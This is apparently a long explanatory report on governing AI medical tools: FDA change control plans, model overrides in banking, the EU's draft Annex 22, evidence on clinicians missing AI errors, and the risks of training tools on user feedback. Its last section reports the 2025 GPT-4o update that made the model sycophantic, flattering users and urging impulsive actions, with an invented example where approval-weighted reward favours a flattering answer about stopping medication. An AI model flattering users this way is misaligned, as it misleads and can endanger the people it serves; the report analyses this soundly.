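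The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what to put in a plan for an AI device. The agency issued the current version on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The FDA's summary of that version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same three parts. The agency also has draft guidance on plans for medical devices in general, and finishing it is one of its priorities for 2026, according to Scott, Prebula and Kontos in *AI as health care*.

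The American Hospital Association says more than 1,240 AI devices have FDA approval, but that total doesn't show how many have a plan. A hospital can check whether a particular product has one before buying it, because the FDA names the plan in the device's authorisation letter and recommends that public summaries describe it.

In the first part of a plan, the manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test individually, so "improve the model using feedback" would be too vague. The manufacturer must also say how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will install the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A plan may allow local versions if it explains which local conditions justify them. The FDA will even consider plans that let software update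 the model automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go.

The second part is the modification protocol, which describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four elements, and the right-hand column shows what each might contain for the bleed detector.

| Element | What it covers | In the bleed detector's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How the manufacturer collects and labels new data, and keeps test data away from developers | Three specialists label each corrected scan without seeing the software's answer; test scans come from other hospitals |
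| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | Retrain after collecting 500 corrected scans; keep the same model design |
| Performance evaluation | The tests, the pass marks and the statistical methods | The share of bleeds found must rise; the share of clear scans correctly cleared may fall by no more than three points |
| Update procedures | How users get the new version and learn what changed, and how the manufacturer monitors it | Publish the new accuracy figures; check results every quarter; go back to the old version if they fall too far |

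These elements address several weaknesses in learning from corrections. A radiologist's correction is only one person's reading, so a manufacturer that relies on clinicians for the correct answers has to explain who they are and how it settles disagreements. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider whether errors in those answers might match the device's errors, which could happen if the radiologists started from the software's outline. Keeping test scans separate would have avoided the main doubt about the retrained detector in Oslo.

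The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, because small losses could otherwise add up. If each update were allowed to lower the share of bleeds found by two percentage points, a detector that started at 92% could fall to 82% after five updates while passing every test.

The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests deal with them. It also covers the combined effect of the changes. Suppose the plan allows the detector to work with a new scanner and to use a lower threshold. Either change alone might add a tolerable number of false alarms, but if the new scanner produces many borderline scores, the two together could add far too many.

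### What falls inside the plan

The FDA gives the example of software that watches intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms without detecting meaningfully fewer real emergencies. If the new version passes the planned tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. In another version, the manufacturer discovers that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

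The bleed detector's manufacturer can use its plan in the same way. Once radiologists have supplied 500 corrected scans, it retrains the model and tests the old and new versions on 1,500 scans its developers have never seen. The results here are invented, and the ranges assume that the two versions disagreed on 32 of the scans with a bleed and 50 of those without.

| | Original | Retrained | Change in percentage points (95% range) |
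|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found, of 500 | 460 (92%) | 480 (96%) | +4.0 (+1.8 to +6.2) |
| Clear scans correctly cleared, of 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 890 (89%) | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |

The retrained model finds more bleeds, by more than chance would explain, but it also raises more false alarms. The plan allows the share of clear scans correctly cleared to fall by three points. The largest fall in the range is 2.4 points, so the new version passes. If the plan had allowed only two points, the version would have failed, even though the measured fall was one point. The manufacturer would have had to record the failure and keep the new version off the market. It could have repeated the test only if it had traced the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

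Other changes to the same detector would have different results.

| Change | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model to read images from a scanner named in the plan | Run the planned tests, then release it |
| Retrain the model but test it on scans used in training | Treat this as a departure from the plan, which probably requires a new application |
| Report which bleeds are likely to grow | Apply to the FDA |
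| Offer the detector for children when the FDA cleared it only for adults | Apply to the FDA |

A manufacturer that departs from its plan takes a serious legal risk. The FDA says that such a device would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and that the agency could seize it or seek a court order. But a manufacturer does not depart from the plan by choosing not to make a planned change, because the plan permits improvements to the detector but does not require them. Any duty to fix a known fault must come from the quality-system rules.

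### Overrides in banking

Banks also change their models through a formal process, but generally approve the changes themselves. For 15 years from 2011, US supervisors' guidance on model risk made overrides part of that process. It told banks to examine why staff overrode a model and to track how those cases turned out. It said that a model often needs revision if staff override it frequently, or if their overrides consistently improve on its results.

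Tracking results makes an override much more informative. Suppose a lending model rejects 400 applicants, and loan officers override it to lend to 50 of them. The model predicted that ten of the 50 would fail to repay, but only two do. If its predictions were right, the chance of a result that good would be about 1 in 800. The officers probably know something about these applicants that the model doesn't, and the bank should find out what it is. The bank can't check overrides in the other direction so easily, because when an officer turns down someone the model would have accepted, there is no loan to track.

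In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance says that users' feedback can improve later development, and that a bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding a model that no longer performs as expected. Its passages on using and monitoring models don't mention overrides. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as new and fast-changing. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, announced that they plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

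The new guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they may still act against unsafe practices. The guidance no longer calls for tracking overrides, but a bank that has done so for years has good reason to continue.

The Federal Reserve still expects a bank to have its models challenged by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. People who favour formal approval can therefore cite banking as evidence that a careful process doesn't always need a regulator to approve each change. The comparison is limited because a bank often bears much of the loss from a faulty lending model, while a patient bears most of the harm from a missed bleed.

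### Locked models in medicine factories

The European Union has proposed stricter rules for medicine factories. EU regulators worked on the July 2025 draft, *Annex 22*, with PIC/S, an international body of medicine inspectors. *Annex 22* covers AI in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data. In these uses, it allows only locked models that always give the same output for the same input. It rules out generative AI and models that keep learning during use.

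A factory could still retrain a locked model on its inspectors' corrections, but it would have to treat the new version as a formal change. The PIC/S draft requires the factory to document any change to the model, the system around it or the process it serves, and to justify any decision not to test the model again. This includes changes to the objects the model examines. If a camera system looks for cracks in glass vials and the factory switches to a new type of vial, it has to consider retesting the model even though the software is the same.

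The draft also allows a factory to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but the factory must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any other manual work. It must also keep records, and for the most critical uses it may have to check every output. At the vial factory, managers could occasionally slip cracked vials into the line and count how many the inspector catches. The model has to do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory also needs to know how well its inspectors performed before it introduced the model.

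In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case where reviewing an AI tool's outputs one by one failed. One of his clients, a medicine manufacturer, built the tool to classify the risk of production problems. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. But when the company compared several months of results by site, it found the tool had rated every problem at one site as low or medium risk, including some that should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. When it didn't find words from that data, such as "sterile", it gave a low score.

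The company responded by requiring a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site where it hasn't been trained. The case partly supports the fifth view, because such a rule would have prevented the problem. But a formal process that relied on staff complaints would not have uncovered it, since the staff had approved every classification.

The draft may become less strict before it takes effect. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected a final document by the end of the year. In *Good manufacturing practice*, a notice for a workshop held in the summer of 2026, the agency said that the comments suggested support for allowing technologies such as generative AI. It asked experts which safeguards could make that possible, how much human oversight would still be necessary with those safeguards in place, and whether some decisions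 are too critical for any combination of safeguards and oversight. Annex 22 was still a draft in early November, according to Pharmaceutical Online.

### The cost of waiting

The main objection to formal approval is that patients remain exposed to a fault the manufacturer already knows about. Suppose that 20 hospitals use the scanner that makes the bleed detector less accurate, and each scans ten patients with bleeds a month. The software misses 20% of the bleeds instead of the expected 8%, which adds 24 misses a month across all the hospitals. If the manufacturer takes six months to investigate, retrain, test and release a new version, the software will miss 144 more bleeds than expected. Radiologists will catch most of those, but if they overlook one in ten, about 14 patients will go home with an undetected bleed.

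Supporters of formal approval reply that a manufacturer can protect patients without changing the model. It can warn hospitals on the day it finds the fault, and hospitals can stop using the detector on that scanner. Both measures are easy to reverse. Switching the detector off could also harm patients, because even on the new scanner it finds 80% of bleeds, some of which a tired radiologist might miss. It may therefore be better to warn radiologists to read "clear" results from that scanner with extra care. This reply is fairly convincing when the fault is confined to one scanner or one group of patients. It is less convincing when the software misses a few bleeds everywhere, because hospitals then have to choose between keeping a faulty detector and having none.

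They also argue that a quick fix can itself cause harm. A model retrained in a week on smoothed images might do worse on ordinary ones, which are far more common. If the 20 hospitals also see 1,000 bleeds a month on their other scanners, and the new version misses an extra 3% of those, it will cause 30 extra misses a month, more than the 24 it was meant to prevent. Testing on ordinary scans before release would probably reveal the problem.

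A predetermined change control plan removes one source of delay, the FDA's review of a new application. The agency aims to decide on most applications of the most common type within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. But the plan helps only with changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and unforeseen faults often come to light through users' complaints. If the plan didn't mention the new scanner, the manufacturer may still have to apply.

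The new US banking guidance leaves more room for urgent cases, because the Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may sometimes need to use a model before it has finished validating it. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A device regulator could adopt a similar rule and let a manufacturer release a partly tested fix only to hospitals with the affected scanner, on condition that a radiologist reads every scan and the manufacturer reviews the results each week. The 20 hospitals would get help sooner, and a mistake in the new version would not affect other hospitals.

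## Do human reviewers catch the tool's mistakes?

All five views depend on people noticing when a tool is wrong. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop* that patients cannot rely on a busy clinician's approval as a failsafe.

In one example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what she takes for a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the tool's answer, the patient may have treatment that does more harm than good. If she overrides it, she has to write down her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. She may also be liable for the delay if the tool turns out to be right. Agreeing with the tool is therefore easier and safer for her, even though she has noticed its probable error.

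Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs. They think this leaves clinicians who are already short of time to find errors in software they can't inspect, and shifts responsibility for the software's safety from developers to doctors. Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in a Lancet viewpoint that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises, calling human review more symbolic reassurance than real protection. They want the organisations that design and deploy the tools to carry more of the liability.

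One reply is that these objections apply only to bad review. Duke Health's *Comment* describes a paper by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who think a clinician's judgment can protect patients, provided the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. Utah's draft law takes a similar position. But a hospital that bought a tool to save time may not want to spend that time checking the tool's output.

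Another reply is that imperfect review is still useful. If doctors catch a third of a tool's errors, a third fewer reach patients, provided that nobody drops another safeguard because a doctor has signed. Some reviewers catch far more. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But misheard words often look odd on the page, and the same paper warns that omissions are harder to spot. It also reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

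### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They caught a smaller share of the jumps after the first half hour. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for a target among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

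Tiredness isn't needed to explain the second result. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, predicts that even an alert and sensible reviewer will miss more errors as they become rarer. Suppose each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Correct outputs score 0 on average and faulty ones score 2, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer corrects every output that scores above some cut-off. If errors occur in a proportion p of outputs, and missing one is k times as bad as making a needless correction, the cut-off that does least harm overall is:

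1 + ½ ln[(1 − p)/(kp)]

The cut-off rises as p falls, because a suspicious-looking output is more likely to be a false alarm when nearly all outputs are correct. The table uses k = 10.

| How often the tool errs | Errors the reviewer catches | Correct outputs the reviewer needlessly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 85% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer's ability to tell good outputs from bad is the same in every row. If a missed error were 100 times as bad as a needless correction, the reviewer should be more suspicious, and would catch 44% of errors even when only 1 in 1,000 outputs is wrong. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a better tool's errors, although fewer errors reach patients overall.

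A tool's errors may be especially hard to notice when it reports nothing. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, suggest that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe, and do so more as they come to trust the tool. The hospital then records the missed diagnosis as the clinician's oversight. They have not tested this hypothesis.

### Experiments with wrong AI output

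In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor dealt with all four. Errors were much more common than they would be in a good product, which should have made them easier to catch, but doctors may take less care when no real patient will read the reply.

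Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors saw the original recommendations, while the other half saw a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

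Doctors who saw advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw only sound advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is averaged over all six cases, so if the sound advice on the other three worked equally well in both groups, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each case that contained one. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT.

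Planted errors may be easier or harder to recognise than those a model makes itself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a model's own errors. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw the tool's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

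The next table is calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

The doctors avoided 31 of the tool's 92 errors, or 34%, which is close to the detection rate for the drafted messages. In all 31 cases, the doctor already had the right answer and kept it. When the doctor's first answer and the tool's answer were both wrong, no doctor found the right one.

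Doctors were much more likely to give up a right answer when they thought a source supported the tool's wrong one. They kept their answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support for the tool's answer. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the sources, so questions with convincing sources may also have been harder. Still, the difference is large, and it is a reason for caution about the common advice to make AI tools cite their evidence.

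Earlier experiments on mammography found even stronger effects. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
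|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites similar work on older software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. These studies show that a wrong suggestion can mislead an expert, but not how often this happens in a clinic, where a useful product would be wrong on fewer than 12 scans out of 40.

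### What happened in a national screening programme

A much larger randomised trial, of about 106,000 women, tested a real product on real patients, with encouraging results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported reading with the usual practice in Swedish screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram.

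In the AI group, the software first gave each examination a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read each examination with a low or intermediate score, and two read each one with a high score. The software also supported the radiologists as they read. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists did 44.2% less screen reading.

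The trial's main safety measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Many of the cancers that screening missed show up this way, whether or not the software flagged anything.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
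| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI support was not worse, and it did. Finding more cancers at screening isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Reassuringly, the interval cancers in the AI group included fewer invasive and fewer large tumours, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

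The trial did not measure how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes, although supporters of human review can point out that radiologists read every scan in this successful system. If they had trusted low scores too much, the single reader would have missed cancers in low-scoring scans, and the number of interval cancers would probably have risen. It did not rise, so any such effect was either small or outweighed by what the software helped radiologists find. The result also supports selective review, since the software directed the second radiologist to the scans where another opinion was most likely to matter.

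*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another trial in routine care, looked for signs of copying by comparing the notes of doctors who had the AI chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who did not. A classifier did barely better than chance at telling them apart. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

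### When the tool is more accurate than its reviewer

A reviewer can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose a tool is right in a proportion a of cases, and the reviewer corrects a proportion c of its wrong answers but makes wrong a proportion f of its correct ones. Accuracy after review is then a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c. Review improves accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, which means (1 − a)c > af.

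In the dermatology experiment, the tool was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. The doctors corrected 31 of its 92 errors (34%) but gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where the tool was right, so their final accuracy was 82.6%. They were much more accurate with the tool than without it, but would have been more accurate still if they had accepted all its answers. If a tool is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 34% of its errors must wrongly change fewer than about 1 in 290 of its correct answers to improve accuracy.

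Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue in JAMA that much of medicine is heading toward a point where physicians make AI's results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they rely partly on an analysis of 106 experiments, in which combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. The essay also suggests that experts distrust algorithms even when told they are more accurate, and that doctors who rely on AI may lose skill. Two of the co-authors have financial interests in AI health care. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

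The conclusion Emanuel and his co-authors reached is compatible with the 2026 reviews cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), which found that doctors with a language model usually diagnose better than doctors without one. Those reviews compare assisted doctors with unaided doctors, while Emanuel's paper compares assisted doctors with the AI alone. A 2024 trial with 50 doctors made both comparisons. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, and that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

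The gap has since widened on some tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. In the study, generalist physicians and Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

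Simulated cases leave out much of what a reviewer may contribute. A patient in a clinic may forget a symptom, describe it badly or mention it only to a doctor she trusts, and some findings depend on a careful physical examination. The doctor may know how the patient was last month, can see whether she improves, and has to decide with her whether another test is worth having. A published case comes with its facts already collected and its diagnosis confirmed. Microsoft also had physicians and the AI work separately, so the study doesn't show what happens when a physician reviews the AI's answer. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a generalist who disagrees with such a system on a difficult diagnosis is usually right.

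Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. A pharmacist who delays fifty safe prescriptions and stops one fatal dose lowers accuracy but probably does more good than harm.

### Remedies for weak review

One popular remedy is to have clinicians record their own judgment before they see the tool's. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment in which this reduced overreliance. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested the order in a randomised trial with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who answered first scored 82%, and those who consulted the AI first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps.

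Having doctors answer first may still be a useful safeguard despite this result. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so anything that made doctors keep their own opinions was likely to lower their scores. A trial with planted errors might have favoured answering first. The transcripts also suggested that the doctors' answers, pasted in with the case, influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis. A hospital that tries this should keep the doctor's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own. Even then the protection is partial, since the dermatology doctors all answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the tool contradicted.

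Telling doctors that they are fully responsible seems to do little for their accuracy. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu randomly assigned 96 doctors to four groups of 24, who diagnosed ten written cases with advice from GPT-5.2. Doctors who read that they were fully responsible got 59.6% right, compared with 59.2% for doctors who read no statement about responsibility. Those told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6% right, though that drop could be due to chance. The fourth group saw a prompt about responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI, and got 71.7% right.

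Liu and Wu suggest that the prompts led to more careful checking. But doctors in the fourth group also agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than those in the comparison group. They may have done better by accepting more good advice, in which case the prompts would not help them catch bad advice. The prompts appear only after a disagreement, so they also can't help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

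Explanations have had mixed results. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and highlighting parts of the image to explain the AI's answers gave no significant protection. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with written reasoning. The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no help.

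When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. The rate was about the same for those who saw only the answer, so the reasoning may have helped mainly by making correct answers more convincing. Radiologists repeated the AI's mistakes most often when they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When the first choice on the list was wrong, they gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. However, the AI made mistakes on different cases in each format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without it.

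The evidence for showing reviewers the tool's uncertainty is more direct. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 AI-trained doctors on six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and the average rating from three different types of language model. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The method resembles Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model and probably has the same weakness. Other models may easily detect an error that a researcher planted but share the errors that ChatGPT makes on its own.

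Managers can also insert known errors to keep reviewers alert. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Suppose a tool makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, and managers add 50 faulty outputs. Errors now make up 5.7% of what the reviewer sees. The formula given earlier predicts that a sensible reviewer will become more suspicious and catch 77% of errors instead of 44%, which means catching about three more of the tool's 10 errors. But needless corrections rise from about 16 to 105, and the reviewer has 50 more outputs to read. This may be worthwhile when the outputs are chemotherapy doses, but hardly when they are appointment letters.

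### A trial that would settle the question

Most of these experiments used written cases, and most lasted about an hour. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that there was still little mature evidence from tools in routine care. A decisive trial would have to measure how well clinicians catch a tool's mistakes during ordinary work, when they are busy and mistakes are rare.

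Clinics that use AI to draft replies to patients would be a good place to run a trial. Researchers could randomly assign clinicians to approve drafts as they do now or with a remedy such as the traffic light. In both groups, software would replace one draft in 200 with a version containing a known error, either a false statement or a missing warning. If the clinician approved the altered draft, the software would hold it back and a second clinician would send a correct reply. Clinicians would have to know that some drafts might be altered, but over several weeks they would probably return to their usual habits.

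The trial would need about 170 planted errors in each group, and so 34,000 drafts per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 35% to 50%. A hundred clinicians handling 40 drafts a day each would finish both groups' drafts in 17 working days. The trial should run somewhat longer because some clinicians are much more careful than others. A panel that didn't know which group a reply came from would also read a random sample of drafts and final replies. It would count how many of the tool's own errors clinicians corrected and how many correct statements they made wrong.

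Such a trial would show how well clinicians review and whether the remedy helps, but not whether they should review every draft. To test that, researchers would need a third group in which clinics sent routine replies without review, after a period in silent mode had shown that serious errors were very rare. They would compare the groups for harmful errors in the replies patients received and for how many patients later needed urgent care. Tracking urgent care would take far more patients than counting planted errors, as the trial at Penda Health showed. If patients who received unreviewed replies did just as well, clinics could spend the reviewers' time on riskier work.

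## Are users' responses a sound basis for changing the tool?

When a doctor overlooks a tool's mistake, the log records an approval, so an engineer who uses the log to change the tool will count the mistake as a success. Patients' outcomes can also mislead engineers, because the tool has often changed those too.

### What an override measures

Researchers have studied overrides of medication alerts for more than two decades. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules about doses, allergies and drug combinations, not from a trained model, but doctors accept or reject them as they would an AI tool's suggestions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. In studies where pharmacists or physicians reviewed the overrides, they judged 29.4% to 100% of them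 appropriate.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Risk to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

These ranges are too wide to support any general rule about whether an override means a bad alert. Reviewers within each study mostly agreed with one another, so the spread probably comes from differences between the hospitals, the alerts and each study's criteria.

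A doctor can be right to override a correct alert. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overrides was that they would monitor the patient. For example, a doctor might prescribe two drugs that can interact and order the recommended blood test. A model trained on that override would learn to stop giving the warning, even though the warning was correct.

Accepted alerts are not always good either. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts about 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and its reviewers found only 28 of them clinically relevant. Doctors had accepted 182 of the 382, including at least 154 that were not relevant.

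Some overrides are dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode most often. Just over two-thirds were appropriate, but the other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or serotonin syndrome, a reaction that can be fatal.

An override also carries little information when doctors override nearly everything. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts are correct, and doctors accept 20 of the correct ones and 30 of the false ones. Of the 950 alerts they override, 80 are correct, or 8.4%, barely lower than the 10% for all alerts. An acceptance is more informative, because 20 of the 50 accepted alerts, or 40%, are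 correct. Supporters of training on overrides propose sorting them by reason, which would help, but 37.7% of the Saudi alerts had no recorded reason.

### Who gives ratings and who stays silent

Ratings come only from people who choose to give them. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians rated 14.9% of the imaging models' reports, and 140 of their 638 ratings (22%) were negative. The true share of unsatisfactory reports could be anywhere from about 3%, if clinicians would have been happy with every report they didn't rate, to 88%, if they would have been unhappy with all of those. Neither extreme is likely, but the ratings alone can't narrow the range. Asking clinicians to rate 300 randomly chosen reports would estimate the share to within about five percentage points, provided they rated nearly all of them.

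Feedback can be biased for or against a tool. Annoyed users may be more willing to rate a tool than satisfied ones, which makes it look worse than it is. But people who have given up on a tool no longer rate it, so its scores can rise as its unhappiest users leave. A tool may also work badly on night shifts, when staff have the least time to complain. Engineers who fix the problems users report will then mainly help the staff who have time to report them.

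Users also can't complain about an error they haven't noticed. Penda's clinical officers gave the first version of AI Consult almost entirely positive ratings, though a panel of physicians later judged some of its advice actively harmful. Training on such ratings would tend to remove the errors that users notice and leave the others, which are the most likely to reach patients.

An unedited draft raises the same problem, because the doctor may have sent it without reading it. Suppose that 5% of a tool's drafts are faulty, and that doctors send 40% of the faulty drafts and 70% of the sound ones without editing. The 40% is about the same share as in the simulation with planted errors. A developer who treats "no edits" as proof of quality and trains only on unedited drafts would then reduce the share of faulty examples by less than half, from 5% to 2.9%.

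Software can help show whether a doctor read a draft by recording how long it stayed open. A 200-word reply takes nearly a minute to read, so one that the doctor sent after five seconds shouldn't count as approved. But the doctor may not have read a draft that stayed open for ten minutes either, because they could have been on the phone.

### What users' ratings did to ChatGPT

Training a model on users' approval can make its behaviour worse, as OpenAI found in April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when, on 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

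OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory and included newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

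An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user who feels better asks whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.58. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

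OpenAI didn't say how much each factor contributed and described its explanation as an early assessment, so it's unclear how much the ratings were to blame. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained the problem more simply, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

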